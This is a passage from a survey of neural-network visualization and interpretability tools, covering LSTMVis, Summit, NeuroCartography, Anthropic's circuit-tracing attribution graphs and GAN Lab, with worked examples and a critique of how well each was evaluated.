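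Strobelt and colleagues combined an edit with a lookup to study a model trained to convert dates such as "March 21, 2000" into "2000-03-21", letter by letter. Changing March to May changes the output month from 3 to 5, which is a causal effect of the input. The displays suggest how the model distinguishes the two months. Attention falls on "r" and "c" in March and on "y" in May, and the encoder's states diverge at the same letters. After "Ma", the nearest neighbours are almost equally divided between March and May, as expected if the state does not yet distinguish them. To establish that the model depends on the attention to those letters, the user would have to redirect it and see whether the month changes. The paper illustrates such a redirection for the last digits of a year, where attention was split between an 8 and a 9.

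Forcing a news summarization model to use "on" instead of "for" made it add the phrase "on world leaders". Different word choices produced summaries of five to thirteen words, and all the alternatives had fairly high probabilities. Strobelt and colleagues responded by adding controls for length and word choice to the underlying system.

### Public use as evaluation

Strobelt and colleagues released both systems with source code and online demonstrations, and they treated public use as part of the evaluation. In the first 300 days, more than 95 people copied the LSTMVis code to modify it. Other researchers applied the tool to a model of business processes and to vague language in privacy policies, and a high-school student used it to learn about recurrent networks. User feedback led to several design changes. Strobelt and colleagues did not compare users of either system with people using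 a plainer tool.

Two months after its release, Seq2Seq-Vis had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. The most common request was for versions that work with other machine learning frameworks. Strobelt told VentureBeat that IBM was discussing how it might use the tool internally. The documented applications of LSTMVis are fairly good evidence that outsiders found it usable. Page views and stars measure interest, but they don't show how often users' conclusions about a model were correct.

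### Why matches can't prove a hypothesis

Matching passages support a hypothesis because they could have contradicted it. If the dimensions selected for "a very marked improvement" had tracked only the word "a", the matches would have begun with "a". They began with different words, so that explanation is unlikely. But the matches are also consistent with other explanations. For example, the dimensions might track the expectation that a noun is coming, which occurs mostly in noun phrases.

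Matches also depend on the texts the user searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a transformer from Google. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about people taking objects out of bags and pockets. The researchers also annotated sets of ten top sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of those for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14 per cent for randomly chosen sentences. A convincing list of matches is therefore weak evidence that the user has found a special part of the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend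 repeating the search on several data sets, which is fairly easy in LSTMVis because users can switch between them.

Even a correlation that holds in every data set does not show that the network uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed particular kinds of information from BERT's internal representations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found no correlation between how easily a classifier could read a property from the representations and how much the model's performance depended on that property.

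In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each unit of a network to zero in turn and measured the effect on its accuracy, a kind of test that LSTMVis lacks. The network had two layers of 650 units, like the one in the noun phrase example, but was trained on text from Wikipedia. It had to give the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. Removing one unit reduced accuracy on these sentences from 92 to 48 per cent, about the level of guessing. Removing another reduced it from 87 to 54 per cent when the subject was singular and the intervening noun plural. On the easiest sentences, removing any single unit had little effect on accuracy.

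Other units carried information about number, but they followed the most recent noun and so were misleading in the difficult sentences. A search for passages that match "the boys" could easily pick up these units and might miss the important ones. The unit that the network needs for singular subjects stores them as a strongly negative value, but LSTMVis selects only dimensions above the threshold, so any positive threshold would exclude that unit.

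## Summit's attribution graph of 2019 and Anthropic's of 2025

ActiVis and LSTMVis show which units of a network respond to given inputs, but not which earlier units made them respond. An attribution graph adds those links. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses one to summarize how an image classifier represents a whole class of photographs, such as all the pictures of one kind of fish. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a graph of how a language model produces a single token. *Summit* comes from Georgia Tech, where its coauthor Polo Chau had also worked on ActiVis, and *Circuit Tracing* comes from Anthropic.

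### Counting the channels that matter for a class

Summit's classifier is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It sorts the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 classes, and the right class is among its top five guesses 89.5 per cent of the time. Summit covers the classifier's nine main layers, named from mixed3a (early) to mixed5b (late).

For image *i* and channel *j*, the software takes the largest number anywhere in the channel's grid, Zᵢⱼ. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because it indicates how strongly a pattern is present, even if it fills only a corner of the picture. An average over the grid would dilute it. The software then turns each maximum into a share of the layer's total for that image:

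shareᵢⱼ = Zᵢⱼ / (Zᵢ₁ + Zᵢ₂ + … + Zᵢₙ)

The software sorts the channels by share and records them, largest first, until the shares add up to 3 per cent. A layer has hundreds of channels, most with tiny shares, so this cutoff is less strict than it sounds. The *aggregated activation* A of a channel for a class is the number of images in the class for which the software recorded that channel.

Hohman and colleagues also considered recording a fixed number of channels per image. That would include irrelevant channels when one channel dominates, and omit relevant ones when many are about equally active. Their formula for the 3 per cent rule stops recording channels just before the threshold, while their description stops just after it. The example below follows the description, since the formula would record nothing for an image whose strongest channel exceeds the threshold by itself.

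Suppose that a layer has four channels, that a class has three images, and that the threshold is 50 per cent:

| Image | Fingers | Scales | Leaves | Wheels | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (10%) | 0 | Fingers |
| 2 | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) | Scales, fingers |
| 3 | 5 (25%) | 9 (45%) | 4 (20%) | 2 (10%) | Scales, fingers |
| Count | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

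Averaging the activations, as ActiVis does, would rank scales first (5.3 against 4.7), mostly because of image 3. Counting ranks fingers first because every image has equal weight, however large its activations are.

### Counting the links between layers

The second algorithm estimates which channels in one layer drive each channel in the next. A convolutional layer computes channel *j* by applying a separate small grid of weights, Kᵢⱼ, to each channel Xᵢ of the previous layer and adding up the results:

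Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + … + Xₙ ∗ Kₙⱼ

The asterisk stands for convolution. Each term is itself a grid, containing exactly what one earlier channel contributes at each position. Summit again takes the maximum:

Lᵢⱼ = the largest value in Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ

For each image and each channel *j*, the software records the five earlier channels with the largest Lᵢⱼ. The *aggregated influence* I of a link is the number of images in the class for which the software recorded that link. Hohman and colleagues used a fixed number of channels because a few large values dominated the influences less often than the activations. InceptionV1 has parallel branches that contain an extra layer. Summit gives a two-step path through such a branch the smaller of the two links' counts.

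In the example, suppose the next layer has a channel for hands holding fish, and each grid of weights is a single number: 1 for fingers, 1 for scales, −2 for leaves and 0 for wheels. The largest contributions from fingers and scales are 6 and 3 for image 1, 3 and 4 for image 2, and 5 and 9 for image 3. If we record only the strongest link for each image, the link from fingers gets a count of 1 and the link from scales gets a count of 2.

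The leaves channel has the largest weight, but its maximum contribution is zero because it contributes negatively where leaves are present and nothing elsewhere. Summit's graph therefore omits suppression, however strong. The maximum can also mislead about positive links. If the strongest scales and the strongest leaves in image 3 are at the same position, together they contribute 9 − 8 = 1 there. The link from scales still counts as the strongest, even though the next channel barely activates at that position.

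### Pruning and drawing the graph

Together, the counts define a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links. Summit finds the important part of this graph with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. The algorithm scores each channel by how often a random walker would visit it. The walker usually follows a link, and is more likely to follow one with a high count. Sometimes it jumps to a channel instead, and is more likely to land on one with a high activation count. Before running the algorithm, Summit divides each activation count by the largest in its layer, so that layers of different sizes are comparable. After 100 iterations, it keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer until they account for 7.5 per cent of the layer's total score.

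In the small example, the activation counts become 1 for fingers, 0.67 for scales and 0 for leaves and wheels. No links lead into this layer, so its scores depend only on the walker's jumps. Fingers receive 60 per cent of the total and scales 40 per cent. A threshold of 75 per cent would keep both and remove the other two.

Preparing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors, and anyone could then explore them in a web browser. The interface draws each layer as a row, with the earliest at the bottom. Each channel appears as a feature visualization, sized by its activation count. Thicker lines mark links recorded for more images. Pointing at a channel highlights its links and shows the ten image patches that activate it most, which helps when the feature visualization is hard to recognize. A slider removes the less important channels.

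Two linked views help users choose a class. One is a UMAP plot in which each dot is a class, placed according to its activation counts in a selected layer. The other lists the classes by similarity to the current one, with the network's accuracy on each.

### Fish, bears and picture frames

The best-known finding concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of its graph have many channels for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Channels for fish bodies and scales first appear in a middle layer, mixed4d, and no channel responds to a fish's eyes, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the training photographs and found that most of them show a person holding the fish. They expected a fish that people don't hold to have a different graph, so they chose the venomous lionfish. Its graph has no channels for people. It shows stripes and quills, and an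 orange fish in water appears only towards the end.

Comparing classes also showed that black bears and brown bears share many channels in the middle layers but have separate ones for fur and faces of each colour in the later layers. The horse cart class starts close to machines such as harvesters and snowploughs, moves near bison and oxen in the middle layers, and returns to the machines at the end. For zebras and green mambas, a few channels in the middle layers stood out so much that Hohman and colleagues suggested, but didn't build, a classifier that uses only such channels.

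Hohman and colleagues didn't test any of these findings by intervention either. The lionfish prediction could have failed, but it was about what the photographs contain. Channels for fingers will be active on pictures with fingers, whether or not the network needs those channels to recognize a tench. Like the ActiVis matrix, the graph leaves out the weights that turn channels into class scores, so it would look the same if hands had no weight in the tench score. They nevertheless write that the tench prediction depends on the channel for hands holding fish. They could have tested this by setting the relevant channels to zero and measuring accuracy on tench photographs with and without people.

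A high count can also be uninformative. While browsing the graphs, the team noticed channels that were strongly active for every class, including one in mixed3a that responds to the edge of the picture. They found five such channels, removed them and recomputed all the graphs. This is a good example of a display helping people find a fault in the algorithm behind it. But a channel that responds to most animals would cause a milder version of the same problem, which removing those five doesn't solve.

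The Summit paper has no user study. Hohman and colleagues presented Summit to researchers at company and government laboratories and discussed plans for long-term studies of its use.

### Grouping channels in NeuroCartography

Summit treats every channel as a separate item, so ten channels for dog faces appear as ten pictures. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021), from the same Georgia Tech group, clusters similar channels automatically. Park, Das and colleagues call channels neurons, as Hohman and colleagues often do.

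The software begins with the 200 images that activate each neuron most. The similarity *s* of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either. Comparing every pair would be slow, so the software uses a hashing method that places two neurons in the same preliminary group with probability

1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

Two neurons that share 36 of their 200 images have a similarity of about 0.1 and an 86 per cent chance of being grouped. With 8 shared images, the chance is about 2 per cent. This step can group neurons for cars with neurons for roads because cars and roads often occur in the same photographs. The software therefore checks whether the neurons are active at the same places in the image, using up to 100 images per group. Neurons need to match on only one image to pass this second step.

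A separate procedure places neurons near each other in a UMAP plot if the same images often activate them. Neurons that respond to dog faces and neurons that respond to dog tails belong near each other in this plot, but in different groups.

NeuroCartography also goes further than Summit towards testing what a link does. When a user clicks a group of neurons in its "concept cascade" mode, the software sets every number in their grids to 1, without any input image, and computes which later groups become active. This is an intervention, but a grid full of ones is unlike anything a photograph produces. The result therefore indicates what the weights make possible but doesn't establish what the network does with a real photograph.

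Park and colleagues presented the system at IEEE VIS in October 2021. They had also run a large-scale human evaluation and concluded that the groups represent coherent concepts that people interpret consistently. The evaluation tested whether people can understand the groups, not whether the network's predictions depend on them.

### Anthropic's replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* builds its graphs from learned features because many neurons are polysemantic. Ordinary SAE features describe the model's state at one point, not the computation that leads to the next, so Ameisen and colleagues instead use a *transcoder*, which learns to imitate that computation.

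Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The transcoder imitates the MLPs. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ, and let y(ℓ) be the output of that layer's MLP. The transcoder computes its feature activations a(ℓ) and its imitation ŷ(ℓ) as follows:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

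JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The second formula makes this a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimizes the error ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. For a feature with activation *a* and decoder weights *w*, the penalty is proportional to tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a), where *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a fairly active one. Training therefore favours a few active features over many weakly active ones.

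The benefit of a cross-layer transcoder is a shorter graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a small model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each reinforcing the next. The cross-layer graph merged them. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other, and this loop disappeared in the cross-layer graph. If the original model has such a loop, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

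The team trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing the MLPs of the 18-layer model with transcoder features gives a *replacement model*. On a varied set of prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's half the time.

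Half is too low for explaining individual answers, so the team builds a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the original's attention patterns and the numbers used to rescale activations fixed, and adds a constant correction for the transcoder's errors. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

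### The graph for one prompt

The nodes of Anthropic's graph are the features active at each token, the input tokens themselves, the corrections (called *error nodes*) and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

edge(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines all the direct routes from one feature to another, including those through the fixed attention patterns. Because everything between two features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose three features with activations 2, 1 and 3 have weights of 0.5, 1.5 and −0.4 to a target whose threshold is 1. The edges are 1, 1.5 and −1.2, which add up to 1.3, so the target is active. Removing the first feature should lower the total to 0.3 and turn the target off, a prediction that researchers can test.

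The paper's main example is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

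Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the software takes the absolute value of every edge and divides the edges into each node by their total, which gives a matrix A. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. The software keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. For another acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a setting that prunes less left 236.

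A person has to do the rest in an interactive display. Clicking a node shows its connections, the texts that activate the feature and the output tokens it promotes. The user names the features and groups related ones into *supernodes*. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because for this prompt it only matters that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering but found no method that covered all the groups they needed. They also found labels written by people more reliable than automated explanations.

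Anthropic's 2025 interface for attribution graphs is visual analytics by any reasonable definition, and it includes coordinated views. The version that the researchers use internally also has a grid of linked panels that can be rearranged. The paper describes the interface in some detail but doesn't report testing it with users.

The arithmetic examples show why the choice of display matters. For sums such as 36 + 59, the researchers plotted each feature's activation over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits produces a regular grid. From example texts alone, the researchers had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but the plots showed that it represented only "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Few other tasks have inputs that fit on a grid, so similar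 mistakes in other graphs would be harder to notice.

### Testing the graph by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They usually multiply a supernode's activation by −1 and observe the effect on later features and the output. In the acronym example, doing this to the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words about sport and another from the name. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other path, as the graph implies.

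For 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Both kinds of pathway are well supported, but the account of how they produce a particular digit is evidently incomplete.

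A broader test covered 20 prompts. The team switched off every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

Some of these successes were easier to achieve than they look. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how the edge was calculated. If the graph has a chain from A to B to C, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, so only the effect on C is a real test. The researchers also chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect, and sometimes needed strong perturbations. Reversing the one feature for "A as the second letter" did little until they multiplied it by −5. Still,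 the experiments could have contradicted the graphs, and Summit's graphs were never tested in a comparable way.

### Where Anthropic's graph fails

Holding attention patterns fixed is the most serious limitation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Interpretability researchers had already explained this in small models with the circuit for repeated sequences described earlier, so Ameisen and colleagues call the omission a kind of regression. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

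Error nodes are another obstacle. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the refusal's source. The graph also omits inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

In a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations discussed later work with the method. Several teams had reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma-2-2b, for example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated features for Texas and then for Austin, with a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The review also describes how the transcoder may distort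 the way models do arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but the transcoder breaks this structure into separate entries in a lookup table.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs, with a display hosted by Neuronpedia, where people had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the review. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper on the library, describes software that lets users find, draw, annotate and intervene on circuits, and that was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users can therefore test an edge with the software that produced it, which Summit's users can't do.

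### How the two graphs compare

| | Summit, 2019 | *Circuit Tracing*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A channel of the network | A transcoder feature at one token |
| Scope | All images of one class | One output token for one prompt |
| Meaning of an edge | Number of images in which a link was among the five strongest into a channel | Amount that one feature adds to or subtracts from another's input |
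| End point | The last main layer, before the class scores | The score of the output token |
| Test | Comparison with photographs and other classes | Perturbation of the original model |
| Known failure | Channels that are active for every class | Attention, error nodes and inactive features |

The pruning methods are closer than their names suggest. PageRank also adds up paths of every length. With *v* for the activation counts, M for the matrix of link weights and *d* for the probability of following a link, its scores are

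r = (1 − d) · (v + dMv + d²M²v + …)

This is the same kind of sum as B, apart from the factor *d*, which makes long paths count for less. But Summit starts from channels that are often active and follows links forward, so it keeps whatever those channels lead to. Anthropic's software starts from the output and works backward, so it keeps what the output depends on, according to the local model. A channel that responds to picture frames can score highly in Summit's calculation without affecting any prediction, whereas a feature with no path to the output scores zero in Anthropic's.

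Summit has an advantage in scope. Anthropic's graph can explain how a model computes 57 + 39, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly reveal how the model adds numbers in general. They suggest merging the graphs of many prompts. Summit's counting is a simple way of doing that for images, but a merged graph can combine links that never occur together. If half the tench photographs showed hands and the other half showed water, the graph would contain both, even though no single photograph showed both.

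Counting would also be harder with transcoder features. Anthropic's team collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all of them, because the transcoder had divided the concept into narrower ones. Counts for a single role would be spread over many features unless someone grouped them first. NeuroCartography addresses a similar problem by clustering channels, but it groups channels that respond to the same things, while Anthropic often groups features into supernodes by what they do in a particular prompt.

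Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts by examining the fixed weights between features. Many of the largest weights made no sense, often because they linked features that are never active at the same time. Multiplying the weights by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together made more of the connections interpretable. Like Summit's algorithm, this method combines the network's weights with statistics from many inputs. Both also tend to miss suppression, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it.

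### What *Circuit Tracing* says about earlier visualization research

The text of *Circuit Tracing* never mentions Summit or visual analytics. Its related work section covers methods for finding and evaluating features and circuits, and case studies of particular behaviours. It names papers by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues as the most similar, because they also use transcoders to build graphs for single prompts, and it lists more powerful visualization tools among its advantages over them. Its authors also hope that better visualization will make the graphs easier to understand, but they don't connect this to research presented at IEEE VIS.

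The two projects still have personal connections. The acknowledgements in Anthropic's paper thank Martin Wattenberg, who had worked with Polo Chau on the visualization system GAN Lab, for commenting on a draft. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on several of the articles that Summit builds on. Hohman and colleagues cite their work on feature visualization and activation atlases, follow their choice of InceptionV1 layers to study, and name their article on the building blocks of interpretability as an inspiration for Summit's graph.

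## GAN Lab: showing how a generative model trains on two-dimensional data

The systems described so far are for people studying a network that has finished training. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) presented a tool that shows beginners a model as it trains. The team, from Georgia Tech and Google, included Minsuk Kahng and Polo Chau, who had worked on ActiVis. The tool runs in the user's web browser, where it trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on points in a plane.

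### Two networks with opposite objectives

A GAN consists of two networks. The *generator* turns random numbers z, called noise, into an artificial sample G(z), such as a picture of a face. The *discriminator* receives a sample x, which may be real or generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and the police. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the following quantity and adjusting the generator to lower it:

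V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise

For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs, at each point, the density of real samples divided by the combined density of real and generated samples. Where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, it outputs 0.75. If the generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of the real data, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

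Early in training, the discriminator can often assign generated samples a probability near 0 of being real, and V then provides only a small gradient for training the generator. When D(G(z)) is 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) has a magnitude of about 1, while the slope of log D is 100. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point.

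### Why two dimensions

GANs are best known for making images, and even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 dimensions. In GAN Lab, each sample is just a pair of coordinates. The "real" data form a simple pattern, such as a line, a ring or two clusters, and users can also draw their own. According to the tool's web page, *Play with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) in your browser!*, such a simple GAN has no real application.

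Kahng and colleagues chose two dimensions because higher-dimensional data would need dimensionality reduction, another difficult technique for beginners to understand. Plotting the data directly also avoids the distortions of methods such as t-SNE, so a gap between two clusters on the screen corresponds to a gap in the data.

The greater advantage of two-dimensional data is that we can draw the functions the networks compute. The discriminator assigns one number to each point on the plane, so a coloured map can show its output for every input in the visible area. For an image GAN, we can see the discriminator's output only for the images we try.

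### What the tool draws

A diagram on the left of GAN Lab's screen shows how data flows. Noise enters the generator, generated samples and real samples enter the discriminator, and two large loops carry the corrections back to the networks. Each box contains a small live picture of its current state. An early design had a long list of settings instead of this diagram, and even machine learning experts found it hard to use.

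A larger panel lets the user overlay magnified versions of these pictures. Real samples are green dots and generated samples are purple. The background is the discriminator's map, which is green where it rates samples as probably real, purple where it rates them as probably fake, and grey where its output is close to ½. Ideally, the whole map fades to grey as training proceeds.

GAN Lab draws the generator as a warped grid. It divides the square of possible noise values into equal cells and draws each cell where the generator sends it. With uniform noise, every cell receives the same share of the samples, so if the generator shrinks a cell to a quarter of its area, the samples there become four times as dense. GAN Lab draws denser cells more opaquely. Early users couldn't tell that the tangled shape had been a grid, so the team added an animation that bends the flat square into the current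 shape.

A pink line on each generated dot shows its *gradient*, the direction in which a small move would most improve the generator's score. The longer the line, the more such a move would improve the score. The lines point towards green parts of the background, which aren't always where the real samples are.

Line charts beside this panel measure how well the two sets of dots match. One of them shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the software calculates by dividing the plane into cells and comparing the share of real and generated samples in each cell *i*:

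KL = sum over all cells of P_real(i) · log(P_real(i) / P_fake(i))

Suppose there are two cells, each with half the real samples, and the generated samples are split ¾ to ¼ between them. The divergence is ½ log(⅔) + ½ log 2, or about 0.14. It would be zero for a perfect match and infinite if one of the cells had no generated samples. Having only two dimensions also makes this calculation practical. A grid with 20 divisions per side has 400 cells in two dimensions but about 10 trillion in ten.

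### Training one step at a time

A training run has thousands of rounds, each of which updates the discriminator and then the generator. Users can let it run, advance it by one round, or update only one of the networks. A slow-motion mode divides each network's update into five steps: run the generator, run the discriminator, compute the error, compute the gradients, and change the weights. The software highlights the relevant part of the diagram for a few seconds at each step.

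Kahng and colleagues illustrate the manual controls with a fictional beginner called Alice. She updates only the generator, and the purple dots move towards the green ones. After a few more clicks they overshoot, because the green background extends beyond the real data. When she then updates only the discriminator, the dots stay where they are, but the background changes until its boundary separates the two colours of dots again. When she alternates between the two updates, the purple dots settle on the real data. Holding one network fixed lets Alice test what the other contributes to training, and neither ActiVis nor Summit offers a comparable experiment.

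### A run that collapses

A second fictional user, an engineer called Bob, chooses data with three separate dense regions and adds layers to both networks. A few seconds into training, the generated samples seem to disappear. He hides the real samples and sees that all the generated ones are at a single point. This is *mode collapse*, in which the generator covers only part of the data (a mode is a region where the data are dense). Bob tries other settings and finds that the collapse happens more often with larger networks.

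The objective helps explain why this can happen. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.6 in the first region and 0.5 in the other two. A generator that spreads its samples evenly gets an average log D of −0.63, while one that puts every sample in the first region gets −0.51, which is better. As long as the discriminator stays fixed, the objective does not reward variety. The discriminator's next updates should lower the 0.6, but by then the generator may have stopped producing samples in the other regions. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that training the generator too much between discriminator updates could cause such a collapse. Kahng and colleagues described its exact cause as an open research question.

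Mode collapse is easy to miss if one judges samples individually. *VEEGAN* (2017) tested GANs on eight clusters arranged in a ring, and counted a generated point as high quality if it was within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre. By this measure, 99.3 per cent of a standard GAN's samples were high quality, even though they were all in one cluster. The researchers could measure the collapse because they had made the data and knew how many clusters it contained.

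Researchers still use two-dimensional data for this reason. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) includes a test on 25 clusters in a five-by-five grid, where standard GANs tended to map large regions of the noise to a few neighbouring clusters. GAN Lab's warped grid can reveal this kind of imbalance because it shows where the generator maps each part of the noise.

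### Many visitors, little evidence of learning

The original paper has no user study beyond comments from pilot users, and Alice and Bob are fictional. *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* (Kahng and Chau, 2020) adds usage figures and a small observational study. More than 70,000 people tried GAN Lab in its first year, and more than 130,000 had tried it by July 2020. A graduate course at Georgia Tech also used it.

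Visits alone reveal little about what people did, so Kahng and Chau analysed 20 weeks of logs from 2019. They recorded 124,293 clicks by 6,828 users, leaving out visitors who clicked on nothing. They then looked more closely at the 1,239 users, about 18 per cent, who had clicked at least 25 times:

| Action | Share of the 1,239 active users |
|---|---|
| Trained a model on another ready-made pattern | 88% |
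| Displayed the warped grid | 61% |
| Drew their own data and trained a model on it | 56% |
| Changed settings such as the learning rate during training | 27% |
| Used slow motion for at least ten seconds | 26% |
| Trained one network while freezing the other | 22% |

The features that best explain how the two networks interact were among the least used, even by the most active visitors. Most visitors preferred to change the data. Kahng and Chau suggest that data may be more familiar to beginners than a model's settings, and that the effects of changing it are easier to see.

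For the observational study, the GAN Lab team gave six people five-minute introductions to GANs and to the tool, then asked them to explore it while thinking aloud. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave average ratings of 6.5 for enjoyment and 5.7 for whether the tool made their learning more effective. The lowest average, 5.5, was for understanding what the generator does, despite the work put into the warped grid that depicts it. One participant remembered reading that separate clusters cause mode collapse and set out to reproduce it, but others didn't know what to try. Five of the six were doctoral students who had taken a deep learning course, although the team had designed the tool for non-experts.

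None of this measures learning. Kahng and Chau explain that the questions used to test students on simple algorithms, such as what happens after inserting a number into a sorted tree, may not suit complex models that depend on chance. They propose other measures, including whether learners can later build a working GAN. They also argue that engagement matters because people who spend more time on a tool may learn more.

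That last assumption is risky. *Algorithm Visualization*, a review of teaching tools for conventional algorithms, reports that students consistently like them, but that experiments have had mixed results on whether they improve learning. Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion Explainer* that 44 of 56 non-experts preferred their interactive explanation of an image generator to a blog post. Their quiz questions checked only that people had used the material, so this result is also evidence of preference rather than learning.

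Several of the same researchers later tested users' knowledge directly. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned non-experts to an interactive tool about language models, a blog post or a video. The 90 people in the final sample then took a seven-question closed-book quiz. The tool group answered 73.3 per cent correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored no better than the blog group. Self-ratings like those in the GAN Lab study can therefore be a poor guide to knowledge.

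Cho and colleagues also report more than 490,000 users, but that number doesn't make the quiz result any stronger. People took the quiz immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show what they remembered later. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly or entirely for signs of inattention, which left 90 and may have made the groups less comparable.

How learners use a display may matter more than the display itself. *GNN101* (2024) cites a review of 24 experiments that reached this conclusion about algorithm visualizations. *Teaching Algorithm Design* (2024) describes a study in which learning improved significantly when the visualization made students predict what would happen. GAN Lab users can make such predictions but don't have to. An exercise could ask them to predict where the purple dots will go before they update the generator, which would also help the participants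 who didn't know what to try.

### What carries over to larger models

A GAN that makes images has the same order of training steps, flow of data and network roles as one trained on two-dimensional data, but lessons about which settings work best may not transfer. When Bob updates the discriminator three times for each generator update, his model trains faster, and he concludes that a stronger discriminator gives the generator stronger gradients. With the original objective, however, a very confident discriminator gives the generator weaker gradients, as the example with log(1 − D) shows. Bob's conclusion may be right for his settings, but a single run can't establish it for GANs in general.

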